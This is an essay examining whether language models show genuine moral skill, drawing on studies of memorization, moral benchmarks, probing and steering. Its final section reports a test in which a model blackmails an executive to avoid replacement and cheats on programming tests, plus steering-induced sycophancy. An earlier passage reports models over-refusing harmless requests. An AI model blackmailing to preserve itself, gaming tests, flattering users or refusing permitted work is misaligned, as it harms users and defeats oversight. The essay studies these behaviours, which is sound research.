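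An older language model called BERT learned a shortcut of this kind for judging whether one sentence follows from another. It tended to predict that the second sentence followed if all its words appeared in the first. This gives the right answer for "The judge and the lawyer left" and "The lawyer left", but the wrong one for "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

Even Othello-GPT seems to use many local rules. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites one that other researchers found. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This rule applies in a vast number of games, so it isn't an entry in a table of games. But it is narrower than the real rule about trapped discs, which is the same for every line on the board. Othello-GPT can therefore represent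 the board, as Yetman says, and still work out what is on it by a collection of separate methods.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training often produces such patchworks, which they call fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if several mechanisms handle a single concept that one mechanism could handle, and entangled if things that should be independent interfere with each other. They compare these representations to software in which programmers have copied the same calculation into many files, with small differences.

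They illustrate the idea with two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a point's position and gives its color, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing ones they found interesting. Users had found a symmetrical shape long before it turned into a skull. The researchers trained the second network in the standard way, adjusting its weights until its picture matched the first.

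In the bred network, the same parts produce both sides of the skull. Changing a single weight can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, and it still looks like a skull. In the trained network, whose skull Kumar's group calls an "imposter", no symmetry appears until the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways.

This is a real but very small example of Block's claim that two systems can give the same outputs but process information differently. Neither network is a lookup table, so a model could be disorganized inside without being a Blockhead. But two networks that each draw one picture can't show that large language models are fractured, and Kumar's group presents that idea as a hypothesis.

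Kumar's group bases its evidence about language models mainly on their mistakes. When the group asked GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it answered nine on all three attempts. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it wrongly answered ten every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but the group points out that it might have learned either a single way of adding or just enough separate ways to cover the usual cases.

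The same could happen with moral judgment. A fractured model might have unconnected mechanisms for whisky, gin and lack of sleep, which would make it more likely than the hotel clerk to miss the danger from a new medicine that causes drowsiness. Such a model would have more skill than the lookup table, since each mechanism covers many evenings, but less than the clerk.

### Grokking

A network can also memorize answers at first and later learn a general method. Grunewald describes an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network with roughly 200,000 parameters to add numbers modulo 113, where totals start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network soon got almost all its training sums right but did badly on sums it had not seen. Much later in training, it suddenly began getting almost all the unseen sums right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement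 grokking.

Nanda's group found that the network had learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle. Each number corresponds to an angle, and adding the angles for two numbers gives the angle for their sum. Because a full turn leads back to the start, totals above 112 wrap around automatically. The network combines the angles using trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A lookup table would need entries for all 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers, whereas this method works for every pair.

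The network answered its training sums correctly both before and after it found this method, so testing it only on those sums would have missed the change. Its basic design also stayed the same throughout. Neither a network's design nor its success on familiar problems, then, is enough to show whether it is memorizing.

It is less clear how often large models go through this change. Kumar's group notes that grokking depends on the training settings and the amount of data, and that a large model learns many abilities at once. They think more data might unify a concept that appears often in training, such as addition, while concepts with few examples stay fractured.

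### Retrieval in one domain, computation in another

Many tasks need both memorization and generalization, though researchers long treated the two as opposites. An English speaker can form "walked" by a rule but has to remember "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies how one network can do both. The thesis *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) goes further and treats memorization as the foundation from which generalization emerges.

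Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, partly separated the two in OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. They estimated how much each component of the model's weights mattered, on average, across a large sample of text. Components that many inputs share matter consistently, while those that help the model recite one particular passage hardly affect the average. The researchers removed components of the second kind from three layers and compared the model's performance before and after.

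| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one problem about sheep in three cities, the altered model correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo's group doesn't know whether the original model had memorized such sums or calculated them with weights it used for little else. Either way, the model relied on narrow components much more for arithmetic than for logic. The researchers also think models' successes on new problems near the limits of human ability are strong evidence that memorization isn't the whole explanation, and models have had many more such successes since.

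Even within one domain, a model may do much better on familiar cases. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for a move in each of 1,500 chess positions, 500 of each of three kinds. The table shows how often two models, at their lowest reasoning settings, proposed a move that was illegal or in invalid notation.

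| Position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Common in expert games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Reached by ten random moves on each side | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who had fully mastered them shouldn't break them more often in unusual positions. When the pieces were placed at random, Gemini found a legal move almost half the time. A table of known positions would do worse, because it could only supply a random move for a position it didn't contain, and only a small fraction of the 4,032 ways to go from one square to another is legal in any position. Gemini had learned something about how pieces move, but couldn't apply it reliably to an unfamiliar board.

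Newer models have replaced both of these, and reasoning makes a large difference. When Pleiss and colleagues let GPT-5 reason at moderate effort, it made far fewer illegal moves, and its average loss per move fell by 72%. It still did worst when the pieces were placed at random. They had no human players for comparison, and they caution that the pattern may not hold outside chess.

*Beyond the Black Box* also reports that reliance on memory varies by task, and that models generalize more in translation and reasoning. Yetman concludes only that models don't always act as lookup tables, and doesn't explain in general when they do. So a model might recall Appiah's published answer to one dilemma but work out its advice to the man with the ailing mother from the facts in his letter. Testing the model on chess or arithmetic wouldn't show which it had done in either case, so we need evidence from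 moral questions themselves.

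## What can success on new moral cases show?

When a model answers a famous dilemma well, the answer may have been in its training data. To test whether a model can judge for itself, researchers write cases that nobody has published. Right answers to these cases are evidence that the model is not just retrieving stored answers, and a simple calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

### Twenty right answers

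Suppose testers write 20 new stories about a hotel guest who wants his car keys, each with a clear right answer. They can't be sure that every story is entirely new, since people have written a great deal about drunk drivers. So imagine a model that works as a partial lookup table. It has stored the correct answers to 20% of such cases and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right. Its chance of answering any one case correctly is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. A second model has a general method that gives the right answer 95% of the time.

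| How the model works | Chance of getting one case right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Partial table covering 20% of cases | 0.6 | 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004 |
| General method | 0.95 | 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36 |
| Partial table covering 90% of cases | 0.95 | 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36 |
| Complete table | 1 | 1 |

The general method is nearly 10,000 times as likely to get all 20 cases right as the table that covers 20% of cases. Someone who initially thought the AI was 1,000 times as likely to be using that table as the method should, after a perfect run, think it about ten times as likely to be using the method. A score of 19 out of 20 still favors the method by a factor of nearly 800.

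The third row shows why the cases have to be new. A lookup table that covers 90% of them and guesses the rest is right 95% of the time, the same as the general method, so no number of these questions could distinguish the two. The calculation also assumes that each case is a separate trial. If all 20 stories are about whisky, a lookup table that matches loosely might answer them all from a single entry.

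A complete table would certainly produce a perfect run, so the run favors it over the general method by nearly three to one. No test score can count against a complete table, so the only reason to dismiss it is that nobody could build one.

A perfect run also doesn't rule out a shortcut, such as keeping a guest's keys whenever he slurs his words. If that rule gives the right answer in 95% of ordinary cases, it has the same 0.36 chance of a perfect run as the general method, and a thousand more ordinary cases wouldn't separate them. Testers could separate them with a case about a sober guest who slurs because of an old injury. If the general method is right about him 95% of the time and the slurring rule only 5%, one right answer favors the general method by 19 to 1, and a second case of the same kind raises this to 361 to 1. Testers can exclude only the shortcuts they think of, but the more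 of these cases a rule gets right, the less it looks like a shortcut.

### Using behavior as evidence without being a behaviorist

Someone who accepts Block's argument can still use tests like these. In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, Bonard (2024) treats behavior as evidence about the inner processes that cause it, much as a doctor who taps a patient's knee uses the kick to learn about the nerves without equating the two.

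Researchers using this method first list the mental abilities that a task requires, according to the best available theory. They then find experiments that reveal each ability and give those experiments to the AI. If it does as well as people, that is evidence that it has the abilities. Bonard's subject is communication, which on most theories requires understanding what other people believe. Psychologists test this with a story about Sally, who puts her candy in a box and goes out. While she is away, someone moves it to a basket. A child who says that Sally will look in the box understands that Sally can believe something false.

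Bonard prefers this method to studying a model's code. Reading the code worked for ELIZA, which had about 200 lines, but modern networks are too complex to understand this way. People also knew that other people could communicate long before anyone understood brains. The method relies on functionalism because it identifies an ability by its causes and effects, which it uses tests to reveal.

Bonard discusses Block's table as a difficulty for the method, since a robot that looked up its responses could pass the test about Sally without understanding anything. Bonard replies that tests should be fine-grained enough to target the steps between hearing a question and answering it, and that they may measure activity inside a brain or a network as well as outward responses. The reply works only if tests can measure this internal activity, because a complete table would pass any test of outward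 responses. But real models can at most be partial tables, and for them a test of a single ability can be very informative.

The same three steps suit moral skill. A theory of skill might require an adviser to notice what matters, weigh it and change her mind when the facts change, and researchers can test each of these separately. However, matching people's results is weaker evidence of skill in a model than in a person, because the model, unlike a child who passes the test about Sally, may have read hundreds of versions of the story along with psychologists' explanations of the right answer.

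### Cases that an imitator should get wrong

Haas and colleagues regard the facsimile problem as a basic obstacle to testing models. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), the problem is that nothing about a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to express. Joshua May, one of the group, told UAB Reporter that models have essentially memorized the internet, including experts' moral questions and the commentary on them. He added that psychologists designed many of those questions to reveal human biases, whereas models have weaknesses of their own.

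The group therefore wants adversarial tests, designed so that a model that is only imitating will fail. One example is a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The baby would be the genetic half-sibling of the man who raises it. According to *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, the case looks like incest but has different ethical implications, and it is unlikely to appear in training data. A model might condemn the arrangement if it matched the story to the most similar texts it had seen. One that considered what is wrong with incest would take into account that no relatives have sex with each other, although it might still raise concerns about whether the son felt pressured or what the parents will tell the child.

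A small change to the story would make the test stronger. Suppose the son and his wife chose an anonymous donor, and the father secretly replaced the donor's sample with his own. Most of the words could stay the same, but the father would now have wronged them both. Stanford's *Moral evaluations*, a set of course notes, compares adversarial tests to pairs of chess positions that differ only in the placement of one pawn but have completely different tactics.

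Haas and colleagues also want testers to vary relevant and irrelevant features separately. May's examples are about deceit. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's verdict should change when the party is added but stay the same when only the day changes. Haas and colleagues also recommend repeating each case with different wording and in different formats.

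Testers need both changes that should alter the verdict and changes that shouldn't, because a model can easily pass a test of only one kind. A model that condemns every lie never changes its verdict when only the day of the week changes. A model that answers at random often changes its verdict when it should, but also when it shouldn't. Scoring cases in pairs exposes both models. For example, if half the guests in a test are drunk and half are sober, a model that always says to keep a guest's car keys gets half the cases right. If each drunk guest is paired with a sober one and the model has to get both right, it scores zero.

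The following predictions are inferred from how each kind of system works.

| Test | Partial table | Shortcut | Sensitivity to what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new case of a familiar kind | Guesses, unless a stored case is similar | Usually right | Usually right |
| An irrelevant detail changes | May change its answer if the stored case no longer matches | Changes its answer only if the detail is its cue | Keeps its answer |
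| A relevant fact changes, but little of the wording does | Often repeats the old answer | Repeats the old answer if its cue is still there | Changes its answer |
| An innocent act resembles a well-known wrong | Likely to condemn it | Likely to condemn it | Sees the difference |

A student quoted in the Stanford notes asked whether people could meet the standard that Haas and colleagues set for models. People probably couldn't always meet it, since irrelevant details sway their moral judgments too. This is a good reason to test people on the same cases, and not to conclude from one inconsistency that a model has no moral skill. Cultural disagreement is a harder problem, and the group doubts that any clever test could solve it. Testers can reduce the problem by choosing changes whose significance few people would dispute, such as replacing six whiskies with ginger ale.

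### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

Few of the tests researchers have run work this way. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on moral competence in language models from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 66 used a fixed set of cases, which newer models may have seen in training. Only 28 checked whether a model's judgments were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and only three tested whether it could tell when it needed more information.

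Almost all the papers also relied on what the survey calls moral packaging, meaning that the writer of each case had already picked out what matters. For example, "Leonard has drunk six whiskies and wants his car keys" is packaged, whereas a real clerk has to notice the whiskies while dealing with lost luggage, ringing telephones and complaints about the shower.

Kilov and colleagues tested whether the way a moral case is presented affects how well AI models handle it. They compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on five abilities, from identifying morally relevant features to recognizing when information was missing. With standard short cases, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. A second experiment used new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models were significantly worse than people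 at identifying those features.

The reversal suggests that success on packaged cases doesn't show that a model could find the relevant facts on its own. It doesn't show why the models failed. They might have relied on a shortcut or just lost track of a longer text. The experiment was also small. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Seth Lazar (2026) says that the dataset his group built for it had only 12 cases. Human judges picked the better of two answers without knowing who had written them, and Lazar now distrusts such ratings because length and style influence them. Garcia and colleagues likewise found that an answer's length and typos affected how much people agreed with it. Newer models have superseded all six that Kilov's group tested in early 2025.

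Lazar describes a larger follow-up in which his group generated more than 4,000 cases and kept the best 1,000. Models listed the morally relevant features of each case, first in a clean version and then in versions with added distractions, such as irrelevant details or a surrounding chat. Current models named largely the same features with and without the distractions, which badly confused a much smaller model with half a billion parameters. Lazar concludes that frontier models "see right through the noise", and that on this test the problem of moral sensitivity in written cases looks basically solved.

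That is an advance on the models of early 2025, but it rules out only some of the alternatives. Because the test compares a model with itself, a model that overlooked the same important fact in both versions would still do well. The distractions were all irrelevant details, so the test doesn't show what happens when a relevant fact changes. A model that reacts to the word "whisky" would also react to it in a story with distractions added. Lazar accepts that the test may be too easy. He has also argued that anyone who has reduced a real situation to 500 words has already noticed most of what matters.

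He suggests using real records of AI agents at work where something morally important happened among many routine events. His group has also labeled 190 first-person video clips, since most of what a camera records is irrelevant. However, the group has no human results to compare with the models'.

### Do models know what to consider?

Some researchers have asked experts to specify in advance what a good answer should contain, rather than having raters pick a favorite. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, about 23 per dilemma. They weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). For Leonard's case, an expert might give +3 to mentioning the danger to other people on the road and −3 to suggesting that he take the back roads to avoid the police.

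The researchers scored the reasoning that models produced before their final answers. They used another model as the grader because people couldn't check so many criteria. The grader's judgments matched those of human experts reasonably well, scoring 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy in its worst category. The tested models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. According to Lazar, the best of them scored about 60–70%. Chiu and colleagues concluded that frontier models' moral reasoning was lacking, and that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics and coding predicted how well it would reason about moral cases.

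Lazar objects that nobody knows what 60% or 70% means without a human score to compare it with. The closest thing to a human score comes from a check Chiu and colleagues ran on their scoring. They asked experts to write high-quality analyses of 30 cases, in about 500 words each. These averaged 0.53, where 1 is perfect. A second group of experts defended the opposite conclusions and averaged 0.55, which suggests that the scoring doesn't favor one side of a dilemma. The models' scores look respectable next to these averages, but the models could write more than 500 words, and longer answers tend to satisfy more criteria.

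Lazar and his colleague Menghang Zhu suspected that the task had held the models back. The philosophers had written lists of criteria, but the models had analyzed each case without knowing what those lists would reward. Zhu and Lazar therefore ran the study in which frontier models wrote such lists and scored as high as 89%. The models also wrote fewer ambiguous criteria than the philosophers had. After Zhu and Lazar removed ambiguities from the human lists, the models' scores on the original task improved significantly. Lazar concludes that models can already reason well about single written cases or soon will.

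This is good evidence that the first results underestimated the models. It is weaker evidence that the models are morally sensitive rather than imitating sensitivity. Many dilemmas about dying patients call for some mention of suffering, autonomy and the family's wishes, so a model could satisfy several criteria with a list that would fit almost any such case. Chiu and colleagues kept half of their 1,000 cases private to prevent leaks, but models trained later may have seen the public half. A model can also list a consideration without using it to decide. Testers could investigate this by changing one fact, such as adding that the patient left written instructions, and checking whether the model revises both its list and its advice.

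### Choices that follow the label

In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. They tended to save humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. Takemoto later gave similar choices to several language models and reported that the models shared many of these preferences. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated Takemoto's experiment on 50,000 scenarios with LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, and got almost the same results.

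They then changed only the labels. When they called the two options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. When they swapped the original labels, so that "Case 2" came first, the model strongly favored "Case 1" regardless of its content.

Oh and Demberg also found that Takemoto's scenarios hadn't divided the features evenly between the two labels, which can make a model appear to have a preference it lacks. If a model always picks Case 1, and Case 1 happens to spare the younger group in 60% of the scenarios, the model will seem to favor the young. With balanced scenarios, some models showed no significant preference on several of the features and were choosing at random. Small changes to the prompt altered the preferences of every model Oh and Demberg tested.

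This experiment clearly distinguishes a shortcut from moral sensitivity, since a label has no moral significance. It shows that the earlier agreement with people was poor evidence of shared values. Even this old model may still have been able to give sensible answers, however. It had to choose with a single phrase, and the researchers excluded answers such as "I cannot choose between the two cases", although they thought these were good responses in principle. In simpler scenarios, where no values conflicted, the model's accuracy was high regardless of how they worded the question.

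A test's format can also hide a model's competence. RIET Lab, a research group, gave twelve frontier models a small test of applying moral principles and traced a large share of their low scores to the output format and the framing of the task rather than to an inability to reason. A model might reach the right verdict but get no credit because it didn't lay out its steps in the form the grader expected.

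*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats models' failures on moral tests as evidence against robust moral competence. Whether a failure is such evidence depends on its cause. If mentioning that it is Tuesday changes a model's verdict on a lie, its moral judgment is faulty, at least in that setting. If the model puts its answer in the wrong place on a form, the error reflects how it fills in forms rather than how it judges moral cases. Testers can check for this by asking questions with no moral content in the same format. A model that fails those too probably has trouble with the format.

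### Good reasons and good rhetoric

Models usually give reasons for their verdicts, often impressive ones. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect that training has taught models to sound morally mature. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the story of Heinz, who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. They had another model sort more than 600 answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages reason about punishment and self-interest, those at the middle stages about rules and what others expect, and those at the highest stages about universal principles.

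The grading model placed 86% of the answers at the two highest stages, where the researchers put about 20% of people. Another 10% were at stage four, the most common stage for adults. Each model's answers also stayed at nearly the same stage in every dilemma, whereas people's answers vary. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". The models they tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which newer models have since superseded.

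These results describe the language that models use, but they are weak evidence that no reasoning produces it. A group of moral philosophers would also score far above the average adult, and nobody would infer that they were only pretending to reason. Kasat and colleagues argue that a system that produces identical outputs for different problems isn't reasoning about them, but these outputs were identical only in their stage of moral reasoning. An adviser might appeal to human dignity both when a patient asks for the truth and when a hungry man steals bread, and still give them quite different advice.

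The researchers' most relevant finding is that some models' reasons didn't fit their choices. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B often gave high-stage reasons for actions that the researchers considered more typical of a lower stage. Across all the models, however, reasons and choices were strongly associated. A choice also probably doesn't have a stage of its own. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons because someone at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug in the Heinz dilemma. And since the six dilemmas are famous, the experiment can't distinguish reasoning from recall.

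A model's stated reasons may not explain its answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* cites experiments in which researchers planted a bias in the prompt and models defended the resulting answers without mentioning it. A good argument therefore doesn't show that the argument produced the verdict. A tester can learn more by changing the fact that the argument relies on. If a model says that Leonard can't have his keys because he has drunk six whiskies, the tester can tell it that the glasses held ginger ale. If the model still says he can't have the keys and can give no other good reason, the whiskies probably didn't explain its first answer.

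### Does the answer change when it should?

Lazar describes two studies that deliberately varied morally relevant features. In the first, he and two colleagues built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement that became steadily more worth choosing. One ladder might run from saving one person's sight to saving a thousand people's. Models compared each version 20 times with the same alternatives, such as preserving an old forest. They should choose versions higher on the ladder more often.

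The models ranked the rungs as expected about 97% of the time, but were less reliable when they compared the rungs with something else. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Some of the remaining incoherence may be due to chance. If a model's true rate of choosing a rung over the alternative is 50% for one rung and 60% for the next, 20 comparisons of each will put them in the wrong order about once in five attempts.

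This study comes closer than most to testing what distinguishes a skilled judge from a lookup table. If the number of people at stake affects many different comparisons in the same direction, the model is unlikely to be drawing on separate stored verdicts. But a simple preference for larger numbers could produce the same pattern, and the study had no human results for comparison. Lazar also warns that the forced choices may not predict what models would do in practice.

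He noticed that models were more coherent about statements that resembled those in their alignment training, the stage in which developers shape a model's values and conduct. He suspects that the consistent character a model acquires in this training may not extend to unfamiliar subjects, but his group has not tested this yet. If he is right, a good record on familiar kinds of cases would make a model look more dependable in new situations than it is.

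In the second study, Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali wrote requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, where helping would harm nobody. For comparison, they included requests that a model should clearly refuse. A hotel clerk might ask how to get around a rule against giving water to passers-by in a heat wave, or one against telling strangers which room a guest is in. A sensible adviser would help with the first request and refuse the second.

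OpenAI's GPT models refused the harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same high rate. xAI's Grok also made little distinction, but it tended to help with both. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them noticeably better. The GPT models would have done well on a test that used only the harmful requests, and Grok on one that used only the harmless requests, but neither result would have shown sensitivity to whether a rule deserved to be followed.

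Even here, a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model can't see the difference. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence (recognizing and understanding reasons) from behavioral competence (being disposed to act on them). He blames the refusals on training that makes models defer to authority, not on a limit to what they can understand. A GPT model might therefore recognize that the rule about water is absurd and refuse anyway, or it might refuse without recognizing this. Testers could ask it separately whether the rule is fair, but a sensible reply wouldn't show that the model had recognized the unfairness when it refused. They would need evidence of what was happening inside it at the time.

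## Can looking inside a model show moral skill?

If skill depends on how a system reaches its answers, the most direct test is to examine the model's internal activity. Researchers can record and alter that activity far more precisely than they can a brain's.

### Reading and changing internal activity

A model's activations are the numbers it holds for each token. Li's group used probes to read the Othello board from them. To look for another property in the same way, researchers record the activations for many texts that have it and many that lack it, then train a probe to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers often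 prefer simple probes because a complicated one might compute the answer itself.

Suppose a tiny model has only two activations. They are (5, 1) and (4, 2) when it reads about two evenings when a guest is unfit to drive, and (1, 1) and (0, 2) when it reads about two safe evenings. The averages are (4.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and subtracting the safe average from the dangerous one gives (4, 0), so only the first activation differs on average with danger. In a real model with thousands of activations, the same subtraction gives a direction, and a text's position along that direction shows how strongly the model represents a property such as danger.

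Intervention means changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. If the activations for a new evening are (5, 3), researchers can subtract 4 from the first number, which they call steering, and see whether the model now hands over the car keys.

Only intervention can show that a model uses the information a probe finds. Footage from a hotel's security camera may show that a guest is drunk, but if the clerk never looks at it, erasing it would not affect her decisions. Yetman's conditions for representation require a causal role for the same reason. Intervention can mislead too, since a big enough change may simply damage the model. Researchers therefore have to check that the change affects the decisions it should and no others.

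Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small, preliminary experiment of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, the model got 48.1% right. They found that internal features that detect harm were interacting with a feature linked to refusal, which kept the model's attention away from the correct option. Turning down the refusal feature raised the score to 93%, even with the statement still there.

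The harmful intention therefore changed Haiku's answers by a route that the researchers could trace and block. But Haiku did about as well as random guessing, which doesn't look much like good judgment. Someone who wanted to withhold dangerous information could decline to answer, and someone trying to mislead the user would pick the wrong option nearly every time.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

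Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating an internal state as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the state to be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, but accuracy is not enough by itself. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that told true sentences from false ones, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth itself.

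Coherence requires the state to stay the same when a sentence is reworded and to reverse when the sentence is negated. The state should also handle combinations, such as two claims joined by "and". But many properties other than truth meet these requirements, including being what most Westerners believe.

Uniformity requires one way of reading the model's internal state to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence that this requirement isn't met. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false differed for positive and negative statements about cities.

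Use requires the model's output to depend on the state. If researchers shift the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false", the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella on a rainy day.

The table below adapts these conditions to three moral concepts. The examples are new, not Herrmann and Levinstein's.

| Condition | Harm | Fairness | Promise-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
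| Accuracy | Registers a gas leak even if nobody in the story has noticed it | Distinguishes favoritism from unequal treatment with a good reason | Registers who promised what to whom |
| Coherence | Gives the same reading for "the fall broke her wrist" and "her wrist broke when she fell" | Gives the same reading whichever guest tells the story | Gives opposite readings for a kept and a broken promise, however the sentence puts it |
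| Uniformity | Covers drunk driving, gas leaks and cruel remarks | Covers wages, queues and exam marks | Covers returning keys and visiting a friend |
| Use | Turning it down makes the model take more risks with people's safety | Turning it down makes the model readier to favor one guest | Turning it down makes the model readier to give the keys to a stranger |

Accuracy is the hardest standard to apply in ethics. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend testing it on settled questions, but on settled moral questions, what is wrong is nearly always what most people condemn, so a probe trained on them could be detecting either wrongness or condemnation. Harm is easier to test than wrongness because whether someone gets hurt is largely a matter of fact. Testers can separate harm from disapproval by writing some stories in which people are in danger but nobody disapproves, and others in which everybody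 disapproves of something harmless.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) also provides behavioral evidence about coherence. In its experiment, researchers turned the moral answers of several models, including GPT, Mistral and Llama models, into logical statements and found significant inconsistency even within a single school of ethical thought. Inconsistent answers are a reason to doubt that one coherent internal state controls them, although a model with such a state could still answer inconsistently if something else interfered.

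### Directions for care, fairness and loyalty

Several researchers have used Moral Foundations Theory to look for moral concepts inside models. The theory divides people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty. It has no separate category for promises.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found a direction for each moral concern by averaging the activations for short scenarios about it and subtracting the average for other scenarios. In some comparisons, the other scenarios broke only a convention, so that the direction wouldn't just reflect odd behavior. They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern, without showing the labels. The models distinguished the concerns consistently with human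 judgments, and steering along the directions shifted their moral outputs predictably.

Directions found with short scenarios also worked on Reddit posts and affected what the models said, which partly meets the conditions of uniformity and use. These results are weaker evidence of skill, because steering a model toward care might make it mention suffering more often without making it better at noticing who is suffering. Researchers could test this by weakening the care direction. If the model relies on that direction to judge well, its advice should get worse in cases where someone may suffer and stay much the same in a dispute over who was first in line.

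Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, asked how such directions relate to one another. A model might have a single direction for anything moral, six unrelated ones, or something in between. Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes on small models that had not been trained as assistants, then measured the cosine between the resulting directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The moral directions were therefore distinct but had something in common, which might be specifically moral or just emotional tone.

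The study also used 300 short dilemmas that set one concern against another, such as care against authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The direction for each kind of dilemma overlapped with the directions for its two concerns 2.7 times as much as with those for a mismatched pair. Most of each dilemma direction overlapped with neither concern's direction, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral tension itself. That would be an important part of weighing reasons, but the probes were trained only to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, so the part that didn't overlap might reflect the dilemmas' subject matter or style. Reblitz-Richardson also didn't use these directions to steer the models' decisions, so the study can't show that the models rely on them when deciding.

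### Desperation, calm and blackmail

The clearest evidence that a larger model uses such states concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and used its activations to find a direction for each emotion. To check that the directions tracked meaning and not just vocabulary, they wrote a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain and varied only the dose. Activity along the emotion directions changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

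They then steered the model in situations that gave it an incentive to behave badly. In one, an AI assistant called Alex learns from company emails that a newer system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 here, because the final version recognized such tests so well that it never resorted to blackmail. In another situation, the assistant had to write a program that added up a list of numbers faster than was realistically possible. It could cheat by writing a program that checked a few numbers and assumed the rest followed the same pattern. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system passes a test in a way that defeats the test's purpose.

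| Change to the model's activity | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with desperation strongly suppressed to about 70% with it strongly boosted.

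Steering also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Boosting "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and suppressing them made it harsher. One user was scared because they believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained that people remember coincidences and forget misses. With "loving" boosted, it called the paintings a profound gift and suggested painting hopeful scenes.

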